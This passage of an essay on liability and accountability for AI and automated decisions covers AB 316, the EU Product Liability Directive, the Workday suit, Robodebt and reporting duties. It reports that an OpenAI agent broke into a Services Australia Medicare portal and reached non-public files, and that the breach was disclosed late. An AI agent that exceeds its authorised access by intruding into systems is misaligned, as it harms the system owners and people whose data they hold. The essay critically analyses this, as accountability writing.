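California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, rules out the last of these excuses. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the fault. The maker of Matthias's learning elevator, for example, could still argue that its behaviour was unforeseeable, but not that the elevator acted autonomously.

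The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, goes further for some harms. It treats software as a product, so a developer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if the developer was not careless. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. They can also presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data, so someone wrongly refused a loan or a flat would have to rely on another law.

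For hiring, that may be discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40, says employers that used Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday says its customers make the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let his suit proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it part of the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. If the agency theory succeeds at trial, a developer could be liable for a pattern of rejections that no single employer would have noticed.

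### What late disclosure costs

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the successor to the department behind Robodebt. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent reached public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

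Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) sets out the delays, drawing on the Guardian and other reports. OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August but did not tell the agency until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox. Staff read the email the next day. They told Australia's cyber-security authorities on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

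For 84 days, Services Australia did not know that an outsider could run commands on its server without a password, so it had no reason to fix the flaw, preserve its logs or look for other intruders. OpenAI could have told the agency nearly four weeks earlier than it did. It said it had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

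The direct damage seems to have been small, but the same delay could do far more harm elsewhere. If a supplier spent 26 days investigating a fault that wrongly cut benefits for 40 more people each day, another 1,040 people would lose money before the agency heard about it.

Organisations should report problems in two stages. The GDPR already gives them 72 hours to tell a regulator about most breaches of personal data, and lets them send details later. A first notice needs only the date, the system affected, what is known so far and the name of someone to contact.

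An audit found that the Australian agency itself took 50 days or more to report 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. A duty to report quickly should bind the public body as well as its suppliers.

### Punishment and concealment

People who expect punishment may hide their mistakes. Gordon de Brouwer, Australia's public service commissioner, made a similar argument when he declined to name ten of the 12 people who had broken the code. He wrote that staff might be less willing to cooperate with the several hundred such investigations held each year if they feared being named. He also thought that people should not lose their current jobs through publicity if their conduct would not have got them dismissed. He named the two former department heads because the public needed to know that the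 most senior officials were answerable.

Many critics thought the consequences were too light. The Point (2026) reports the Greens' complaint that the scheme's architects had "walked away scot-free". Andrew Wilkie (2026), an independent member of parliament who had warned about the scheme in 2016, called the corruption findings "a rare moment of accountability" but thought victims would struggle to reconcile the lack of criminal referrals with the harm. De Brouwer had apologised on behalf of the public service, but an institution's apology does not identify who ignored the warnings.

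Robodebt only weakly supports the fear that punishing officials makes them hide what went wrong. Officials hid the legal problem for years when few of them had been punished for anything, and the Royal Commission attributed much of their behaviour to pressure for savings, which leniency would not have removed. But the anti-corruption investigation does show a conflict between finding out what happened and punishing people for it, because admissions that helped establish the facts could not be used to help convict anyone.

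Aviation regulators treat mistakes and concealment differently. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover deliberate violations or crimes. A benefits agency could promise not to discipline an officer who promptly reports approving a wrongful cut. Punishing that officer for a faulty system would make them a moral crumple zone and discourage colleagues from reporting their own mistakes.

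A manager who receives a warning and suppresses it should get no such protection. To make warnings harder to suppress, the agency could require a named person to answer each serious one in writing by a deadline. The Royal Commission recommended a similar rule for draft legal advice, under which officials should either have it finalised within three months or record why not. Under that rule, anyone leaving the August 2018 advice in draft would have had to record a reason by November 2018, when the scheme still had a year to run.
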